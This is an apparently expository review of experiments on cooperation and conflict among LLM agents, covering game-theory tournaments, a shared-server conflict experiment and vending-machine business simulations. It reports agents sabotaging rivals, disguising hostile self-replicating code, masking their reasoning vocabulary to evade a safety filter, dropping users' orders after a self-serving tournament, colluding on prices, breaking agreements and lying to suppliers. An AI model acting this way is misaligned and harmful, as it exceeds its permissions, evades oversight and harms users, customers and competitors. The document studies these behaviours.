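Those tournaments copied the strongest strategies by a fixed formula. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations that leaves more to chance. At each step, the simulation picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This continues until every agent is the same type.

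If all types earn the same, each type's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so a type that starts with 4 of 12 agents takes over 33% of the time. If that type earns a steady 10% more than the others, its chance rises to only about 47%, so a better strategy often loses in a population this small.

Zúñiga Bolívar asked each of four models to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model then turned its descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Each population had 12 agents, and an agent of a given type drew one of that type's 25 strategies at random for each match. In some runs, every move had a 10% chance of being flipped by accident. For the prompt that asked for strategies directly, the table gives the share of 500 runs in which aggressive agents took over.

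| | Equal start | Equal start, with accidents | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Cooperative agents won some of the remaining runs, and neutral agents won the others. Without accidents, the difference between the two hardly matters, because they nearly always cooperate with each other.

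The payoffs show why aggression did so badly. Claude's cooperative agents average 3.0 points a round against each other, while its aggressive agents average 1.0 against each other. When the two types meet, each averages about 1.9, so the aggressive agent gains almost no advantage. The cooperative strategies retaliate, and the few points the aggressive agent gains before they do are negligible in a match of 1,000 rounds.

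Accidents weaken this protection because tit-for-tat players retaliate against mistakes as well as attacks. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. In a long match with accidents, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Accidents made aggressive takeovers more common for every model and prompt style.

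Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies also helped the aggressive agents. Claude's took over 23% of the time from an equal start, up from 2%, and 59% of the time when they began as the majority, up from 12%. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that prompts meant to improve strategies may therefore make aggression more viable. But Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies were much less aggressive. Two of them averaged 2.4 points a round with each other, up from 1.0, so a takeover did far less damage. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are more worrying, because its aggressive agents took over 21% of the time from an equal start after rewriting and still averaged only 1.5 points with each other.

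Because each model coded its own strategies, differences in programming skill could be mistaken for differences in disposition. In *Not a Monolith*, a follow-up on Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini write all the programs. With direct prompts and an equal start, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen's aggressive strategies were the most uncompromising. They never cooperated, so they earned only 43% as much as its cooperative strategies and were less likely to spread.

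Each population in both studies used strategies from only one model, so the results concern which instructions would spread among users of one model, not which model would displace the others.

### Groups too large for retaliation

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put individual gain first, and that selection mostly favours exploitation. Their conclusion was much more pessimistic than that of Zúñiga Bolívar, who used a method that three of them had helped to devise.

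Six models each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for three games that last 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. In the threshold game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute keep an extra unit. In the shared resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows. If everyone harvests moderately, the stock recovers fully and each player gets 2 units a round, or 40 in total. If everyone harvests as much as possible, each gets 4 units in the first round and nothing after that.

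Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and one of the two attitudes. After every generation, the 64 most successful users kept their choices. Each of the others copied a user, selected with a probability proportional to that user's payoff, and the copied choice then had a 10% chance of changing at random. The table shows the most common choice at the end and how many of 100 simulations it won.

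| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) |
| Threshold | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, both exploitative (50 each) | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) |
| Shared resource | Gemini 2.5 Flash, collective (91) | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (98) |

In the shared resource game, groups of four achieved 73% of the possible gain over the worst outcome, and groups of 64 achieved 5%. Willis and colleagues suggest that restraint survived in the small groups because some of them consisted entirely of restrained agents by chance, which almost never happens in a group of 64. The fully restrained groups did so well that many users copied them.

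The number of players in each game is probably the main reason the results look so different from Zúñiga Bolívar's. With two players, retaliation hurts only the defector. In a public goods game with 64 players, a player who stops contributing gains about 0.97 units a round, and each of the others loses about 0.03. If another player retaliates by withholding its own contribution, the defector loses only about 0.03, and so does every player still contributing. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, likewise found that group size strongly affects how populations of language models behave.

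The matches also lasted 20 rounds instead of 1,000, which makes early exploitation more valuable. Users could switch models, and an exploitative strategy from Claude could earn points from the trusting strategies of five other models, whereas in Zúñiga Bolívar's populations it would have met only strategies that Claude had written. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions population size and selection method as possible explanations, but no one has yet varied these features one at a time in an experiment.

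The claim about newer models conflicts less with Zúñiga Bolívar's findings than it seems to, because Willis and colleagues measured how well a group does when users ask for exploitation, while Zúñiga Bolívar measured how often aggression spreads. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged about 1.05 points a round, compared with 1.81 for the older ChatGPT-4o's. A population of the newer model's aggressive strategies would be worse off, but because they scored so poorly, they also took over less often from an equal start (2% against 14%).

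Some of the older models also did well, but perhaps because they couldn't follow the instruction to exploit. Mistral 7B's groups escaped the worst outcome, and its exploitative strategies hardly differed from its collective ones. DeepSeek R1 is a better example of useful restraint. In the public goods game, its groups did well even when every user had asked for exploitation, whereas groups of exploitative Claude agents received the minimum possible payoff.

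### Reputation among strangers

Retaliation also fails if players never meet the same partner twice. But if they can see each new partner's record, they can still punish exploitation by refusing to help an agent that harmed its previous partner. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, one of the first selection experiments with language models.

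Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds with changing partners. In each round, one agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Donors could see how the recipient had recently behaved. After the last round, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, giving increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined with GPT-4o. The Claude agents did even better when they could spend units to punish others, but agents built on the other two models did not benefit from this option.

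The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because all three models are obsolete and the design had no neutral control of the kind described in the previous section. The developers' ranking by cooperativeness has also changed. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, although that study used a different game.

The theory behind the experiment explains why reputation is harder to sustain than direct retaliation. Suppose that giving costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and that donors help only those with a good record. Free riders can't spread if

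qb > c

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. If gifts double in value, donors must know the record more than half the time. But a donor who refuses to help a free rider also damages its own record if observers look only at whether it gave. Agents that help everyone avoid this problem and can become more common, and then free riders can live off them, as predators lived off the Mice in Maynard Smith and Price's simulations. The rules that prevent this have to treat refusing a bad recipient as justified, so observers need to know about the recipient's past as well as the donor's.

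### Mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other ways of protecting restraint. They told six models to maximize their own points in four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and a game in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. Without any of these protections, every model except GPT-4o nearly always chose the selfish move.

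In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The simplest protection against defection is to repeat the game, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under the reputation mechanism, each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it. For example, it could promise to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If a player's rival delegates, the player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting without the mediator. If the rival defects without the mediator, the player earns 1 either way, so delegating never earns it less than defecting.

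A contract changes the payoffs directly. If a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves, then vote on which proposal to use.

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. They first averaged the scores in an even mixture of the six models, then let the mixture change for 1,000 steps under the replicator dynamics, in which more successful models gain users.

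| Protection | Even mixture | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of the partner's partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made the outcome almost perfect when the game had repetition, a mediator or a contract, and worse when it had none of these. Under these rules, models that failed to cooperate scored worse than those that cooperated, so they lost users. This is the clearest evidence from language models that competition can reward restraint.

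All four protections can support full cooperation in theory, but in practice reputation did much worse than the others. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, which is nearly the opposite of how a reputation system should work. The proof for reputation assumes fuller records, but showing the models more of the history lowered the scores further. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, and that a few uncooperative agents may spoil relations for everyone when partners keep changing.

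Mediators and contracts depend on an institution that all the players trust, while repetition requires only that players are likely to meet again. The next section describes agents that reached truces without an enforcer. The near-perfect results also come from selection among six existing models, none designed to find loopholes in a contract. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four protections, so a population that starts with mostly defectors might never become cooperative.

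### When the victims disappear

The average scores don't show the large changes in individual models' scores. In the next table, the first number in each cell is a model's score in the even mixture, and the second is its score against the population that selection produced.

| | No protection | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 / −0.03 | 0.62 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.80 |
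| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 / −0.02 | 0.63 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.06 / 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 / −0.06 | 0.65 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 1.14 / 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 / −0.34 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 / −0.06 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 |

Without protection, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It scored less than it would have if everyone had defected, and the other five models scored more. Selection then removed GPT-4o, and the other models lost the extra points they had been taking from it. GPT-5.2 scored highest in the even mixture, but it lost about 85% of its advantage over universal defection when the population changed.

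Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning started with a score of 1.14, which is more than it could earn if everyone cooperated, so part of its score must have come at other models' expense. Its score fell to 1.00 as the population changed, but remained the highest. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from the second-best score in the even mixture to the second-worst by the end, because its weaker partners lost users and it did badly against the models that replaced them.

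By contrast, Claude's score under contracts rose from 0.56, the second-lowest at the start, to 0.80. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous, and its score rose because it met fewer defectors as GPT-4o and Qwen lost users. Its scores varied most from game to game under contracts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

A company that tests purchasing agents against today's average competitor could therefore easily choose the wrong one. An agent that profits from naive rivals will top the rankings while those rivals are common, but its advantage will shrink as their owners replace them. An agent that cooperates reliably but loses a little to defectors may look mediocre in the same test and do better later. The better purchase depends partly on how quickly other companies change their agents.

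### Agents that read each other's programs

A player can protect itself without an institution or a second meeting if it can read its rival's program before they play. For example, its own program could cooperate if the rival's code is identical and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and earn 3 points each. If one player changes its program to defect, the two programs no longer match, so the other defects too and the first earns only 1. The two copies form what game theorists call a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing its own.

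Demanding identical code is impractical for agents from different firms, so they have to judge what unfamiliar code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability by having language models predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

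Honesty can earn more than deception even if agents sometimes misjudge each other's programs. Suppose that in a single round agents cooperate only with programs they judge to be cooperative, and that they mistake a deceptive program for a cooperative one with probability e. The deceptive program earns 5e + (1 − e) on average. Agents that always recognise each other as cooperative earn 3, so deception earns more only if it succeeds more than half the time. At an error rate of 16%, the deceptive program would earn 1.64. Programs written to mislead might succeed more often than the ones in this test, which nobody had written for that purpose.

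The Kimi K2 agents from the first section faced such programs. In ten successive matches, each agent wrote a new program after studying its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also inspect each other during play. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that only the agents with deceptive instructions often used feints, and that they tried to exploit their opponents the most. But they did not outscore their opponents by much. Agents with cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against tricks they had seen, and lost only a moderate number of points to the other types.

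This helps explain why deceptive agents couldn't invade a cooperative population in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs became simpler from match to match as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which are easy to write and hard to exploit. But a population of deceptive agents was also stable, so reading code protects cooperation where it is already common but doesn't create it.

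Plain score-maximizers displaced both other types in the coin game, where reciprocity is much harder to program. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects and loses 2 whenever its rival takes a coin of the agent's colour. If both players grab the nearest coin, the gains and losses cancel out on average, but if both take only their own colour, both gain points. To enforce that restraint, a program has to track positions on a grid and recognise when a rival has gone after the wrong coin. The agents' programs generally grew more complex over the ten matches, but score-maximizers still displaced the cooperative type.

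The protection also depends on each agent running the code it has shown. In these experiments, the game guaranteed this by executing the submitted programs. Two competing firms would need a way to verify this and would have to be willing to show each other how their agents make decisions.

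## Agents given incompatible orders on one server

Agents on a real computer have more options than players in a repeated game, who can make only the moves that the rules allow. Some of these options stop a rival from acting at all. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had such options and a reason to use them.

In each run, Anthropic put three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine, which the copies shared, ran a Python program, and each copy had orders to translate it into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no copy had information about the others. All three had administrator rights on the shared machine, so any of them could shut the others out. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours.

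### From interference to sabotage

The copies soon came into conflict. When one installed its version, it undid another's work, and the other treated this as deliberate obstruction. With every model Anthropic tested, agents went on to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. They disabled rivals' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' work, and disguised hostile code, some of it self-replicating, as another agent's.

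The agents' first mistake was to misjudge motives, because an overwritten file looks the same whether the agent responsible is hostile or following another user's orders. But once the victim retaliates, the first agent has real evidence of an attack. Two tit-for-tat players can get stuck in a similar cycle after one accidental defection.

Runs could end in four ways:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out;
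- by passivity, when all but one agent refused to continue;
- by truce, when all three agreed to a resolution, such as standing down; or
- without a settlement, when the four hours ran out.

Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 runs with a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. Those two models left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

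In many of the truces, agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They left notes apologising and explaining the conflict, removed their hostile code, and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

Each agent knew only its own orders, so the agents could understand the conflict only by sharing what they knew. Anthropic tested this ability separately by having groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This advantage may help explain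 Mythos 5's truces, but one model leading on two tests is weak evidence of a causal link.

A truce also requires an agent to judge whether a rival is telling the truth. In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

All the agents were Claude models, and other developers' models may behave differently. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes tests in which AI managers directed AI subordinates. It reports existential threats in 89 of 120 conversations led by other developers' models and in 1 of 60 led by Anthropic's. Threatening a subordinate isn't the same as sabotaging a rival, but the gap between developers is a reason not to expect a 98% truce rate from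 every advanced model.

### What striking first achieved

A lockout could end the conflict quickly because the losers could no longer respond. A Mythos Preview agent considering a lockout called it "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable. An agent that refused to fight gave up its user's task, because it left the server to whichever agents kept fighting.

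Suppose an agent values a working server in its own language at 1, a working server in another language at 0.4, and an endless fight at 0. A truce that gives each of three languages an equal chance is worth (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. If a failed lockout leads to an endless fight, the agent should try one only when it is more than 60% likely to succeed. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will lock this agent out while it is proposing a truce. Holding back is then worth only (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, and the preemptive motive is the resulting fall in the threshold from 60% to 50%.

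An agent that cares only about its own orders has much lower thresholds, 33% without the fear of a lockout and 17% with it. Restraint in this contest therefore depends on the agent giving some weight to what happens if its language loses.

The calculation may also explain why greater capability alone didn't bring restraint. A more skilled agent is more likely to succeed in locking out its rivals, which makes force more attractive unless its goals change too. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5 in truces, which puts it ahead of Mythos Preview.

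In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the fight by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. An agent in control of the server can safely make peace, because its rivals can't attack while it negotiates. Mythos 5's 98% measures how conflicts ended, so it includes runs in which an agent struck first. The share of runs in which every agent held back throughout must be lower.

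Anthropic didn't copy the successful agents or retire the others, so the experiment had no selection. If users kept only agents that finished their orders, they would keep the winner of a lockout and drop the agents that had stood aside. They would also drop all three agents after a truce that stopped work until a human replied. Users who counted the damage to other people's work would choose differently. It isn't clear how a Mythos 5 agent would do against a rival that kept attacking, because every run used three copies of the same model.

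### Tournaments and dropped orders

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They compared how well the program performed in each language and gave the server to the winner. The losers kept to the result even though, unlike the contracts in the previous section, it was not enforced by anyone. Any rule that all the contestants accept can end such a contest without a fight, as "the first to arrive keeps the resource" does for the animals in the hawk–dove game.

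A performance test is easier to slant than a lottery. In one run, the Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language. It described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing a measure to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the test, lost, and stopped pursuing their users' orders.

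The users had not agreed to any of this. Someone who asks for Go may have reasons unrelated to speed, such as a team that already knows the language. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, emphasises that two of the three users lost their task even though the truce succeeded. At least two users would have been disappointed whatever the agents did, but the tournament let the agents decide which two. Agents that stopped and asked a human left that decision to people, though this caused a delay.

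Restraint toward a rival can therefore conflict with loyalty to an owner. If two purchasing agents agree to hold a contest for the last batch of a component, the loser's factory may have to close for a week because of an agreement its managers never saw. Anthropic describes the wider problem as a trade-off between the benefits of autonomy and human oversight.

### Fights without incompatible orders

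The same blog post describes the experiment as closer to a stress test than to ordinary work, because the design guaranteed a conflict and gave every agent the power to win it by force. But agents have also fought without such a design. The system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case from the company's internal use. When Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, so they shared files and a limit on requests.

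The agents' orders didn't conflict, yet many of them shut down other agents that shared their resources. They protected themselves with decoys and disguises, and some wrote programs to remove duplicates automatically. Some mistakenly blamed the shutdowns on a safety filter that reacted to certain words in their reasoning. They therefore saw no reason to make peace with the other agents, and began to disguise their vocabulary.

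Anthropic found only one such case in the internal traffic it monitored, so these fights seem to be rare. Yet it involved the model that later reached truces in almost every run of the experiment. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that more aggressive training may make agents overeager to finish their tasks, so that smaller and smaller mistakes lead to conflict even where agents are supposed to cooperate. Training them to resist exploitation could make this worse by tying them more closely to their current goals. But agents that yield too easily invite exploitation, and Anderson doesn't think anyone yet knows how to balance these risks.

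Early warning can prevent some of these conflicts. *MPAC* (2026) describes a coordinator program that compares agents' plans. In one test, two Claude agents planned to change the same two files of a web application, one to fix a security flaw and the other to improve the code. The coordinator reported the overlap, and when asked separately, both agents said the security fix should go first. This dispute was easier than the one over the server because the agent improving the code could still do its job afterwards.

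Agents can also avoid conflict by working separately, though this isn't possible with one server and three incompatible orders. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but much of their work clashed and never became part of the game. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

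### Copies that act alike

Three copies of one model are unusual rivals because they tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started on an early version of the fantasy game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs chose the same title for their first story. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, though still much less than people in the same situation. They will vary more because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

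This similarity can prevent an agent from gaining by striking first. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Defecting earns more than mutual cooperation only if the rival is still cooperating, and here the rivals were defecting too.

An agent that knew its rival would always make the same choice as it did could justify cooperating, because the only possible outcomes would be mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is worse for both. Causal decision theory, which counts only the consequences that an action causes, rejects this argument because neither agent's choice causes the other's. Anthropic reports that, in hypothetical problems where such arguments matter, Mythos 5 chooses as causal decision theory recommends less often than earlier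 models did. The simultaneous defections suggest that agents can act alike without using their similarity to cooperate.

Copies that all make the same bet can also lose it together, as with the shared gambles discussed earlier. Anderson similarly argues that a situation that leads one copy to misbehave will probably affect others too. A monitor built on the same model may share the fault, so he recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from a different family.

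Agents can also harm each other without hostility. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a reason to send requests more often. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and places go to requests at random. Each agent gets 10% of the places. If one agent sends 30 requests a second while the others still send one, its share rises to 77%. If all ten send 30, each gets 10% again, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

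In a pricing experiment, agents held back from competing on price, at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost and try to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

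Suppose four sellers pay 10 for each unit and 100 customers buy one unit each from the cheapest seller. If all four charge 20, each earns 250 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 earns 900 that round but nothing afterwards if the others respond with a lasting price war. Undercutting is then more profitable only if the chance of another round after each one is below about 72%. With eight sellers, this threshold rises to about 86%, because each has a smaller share of the profits to lose.

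Even without the private channel, the agents didn't compete. They watched a public list of offers and matched each other's prices to the penny. Such a list helps sellers collude because they can see a price cut and retaliate in the next round. Copies of one model may settle on a common price without discussion especially easily, whereas agents running different models have made price agreements and then broken them, as the next section describes.

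## Rival models in simulated businesses and societies

### Price agreements between vending machines

Copies of one model may find it easy to keep to a common price, but agents from different companies have more reason to doubt each other. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has such agents compete in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money by finding suppliers, setting prices and answering customers' complaints. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models can email, trade with and pay each other. They know their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

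In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The wholesale price was $1.50. As soon as its rivals agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then demanded that the simulated management fine or disqualify Opus 5.

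Management never intervened, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automated reply. Only the models themselves could therefore punish a seller that broke the price agreement, and matching its price cut is a very weak punishment. Suppose 90 customers a day each buy a drink from the cheapest machine, and divide evenly between machines with the same price. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. A seller that drops to $2.14 earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 on the first day, then $19.20 a day once the others match it. It gains $38.10 on the first day and loses 30 cents a day afterwards, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain.

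If the others cut their prices to $1.50 instead, the seller that cheated loses its gain within two days. But nobody earns anything at that price, so the punishment costs the other sellers as much per day as it costs the cheater.

The models' goal added to the incentive to cheat on price agreements. Andon Labs told them to make more money than the other models, and an agreement that everyone keeps puts no model ahead.

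Over its six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. It proposed or joined price cartels in every game, sometimes while already planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. It also began selling stock to its rivals, offering discounts only if they kept to the retail prices it wanted. It could then punish them by withholding the discount, which was a stronger penalty than matching their prices, and it also threatened price wars.

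Breaking a price agreement harms the rivals that trusted it but lowers prices for customers, who would pay more if the cartel held. The count of 11 therefore measures how Opus 5 treated its competitors, and a model with a lower count may have treated its customers worse.

### Did breaking agreements pay?

TechFeed reports that Sol won the contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some press reports say that Opus 5 won. TechRepublic, for example, gives it a record balance of $11,182 in competition, but that figure comes from a separate test in which each model runs a machine with no rivals.

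Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a second contest, held in September, between newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The table compares the two contests with the solo tests.

| | Average balance alone | Balance against rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
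| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The income figures don't support the idea that Opus 5 won because it broke agreements. It broke the most agreements and lost the largest share of its solo income when it had rivals. Opus 5.5, which considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, lost the smallest share. These results are far from proving that honesty raises income, because the two models faced different opponents, the September contest had only four games, and Opus 5.5 had less solo income to lose. The solo averages are also uncertain, with Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* giving margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

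GPT-6 Sol earned 56% more than Opus 5.5 when each ran a machine alone, with nobody to collude with, and 30% more in the contest. The results therefore don't show that Opus 5.5 lost because it refused to collude.

Refusing refunds didn't decide the July contest either. Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead. If both totals cover the same games, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game compared with Sol, less than 2% of its final balance. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty.

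The thirty refusals are good evidence of deliberate restraint, because the model thought about collusion and turned it down. Recognising a legal problem isn't enough by itself, since Opus 5 once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Neither of Opus 5.5's opponents colluded in the September contest, so the contest doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would fare against a rival that formed cartels and then undercut them.

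Opus 5.5 was also less scrupulous with its suppliers. It once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A buyer may therefore learn little from an agent's restraint toward competitors about how it will treat everyone else.

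The link between honesty and income is weak across the wider set of models. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less.

Restraint hasn't grown steadily from one version to the next, either. In an early contest, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold snacks to desperate rivals at a large markup. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often. Claude Fable 5, which came next, was the only model to initiate collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan to lock a competitor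 into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 formed cartels in every game, but Opus 5.5 didn't form any. These changes happened within about eight months. The contests didn't cause them, since no model was copied or retired for its score.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson stresses that nobody tells the models to misbehave. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he argues that an ordinary business goal can make unacceptable strategies attractive, just as the chance of getting away with it makes tax fraud attractive. But the goal in the contest is harsher than most businesses' goals. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes the instructions for an earlier contest with Claude Mythos Preview, which threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A firm that wants a decent profit from its agent need not tell it to beat every competitor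 or face shutdown.

The models also knew that they were in a simulation, and might have behaved differently in a real business. Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that current models can. Andon Labs treats the results as observations rather than a sound basis for ranking the models' trustworthiness.

### Societies of ten agents

Emergence AI, a start-up that builds AI systems for businesses, set out to test whether a whole society of agents would last, whereas the vending contest was about which agent would win. Fortune (2026) reports that the company planned five simulations of 15 days each. A single model ran all the agents in each of the first four simulations, and a mixture of models ran them in the fifth.

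Every world had ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a police station and a town hall. According to NDTV, all the worlds had the same laws, which banned theft, deception and the destruction of property. The table shows what happened in the four worlds that each used a single model.

| Model | How long the society lasted | Crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | All 15 days | 0 | 10 |
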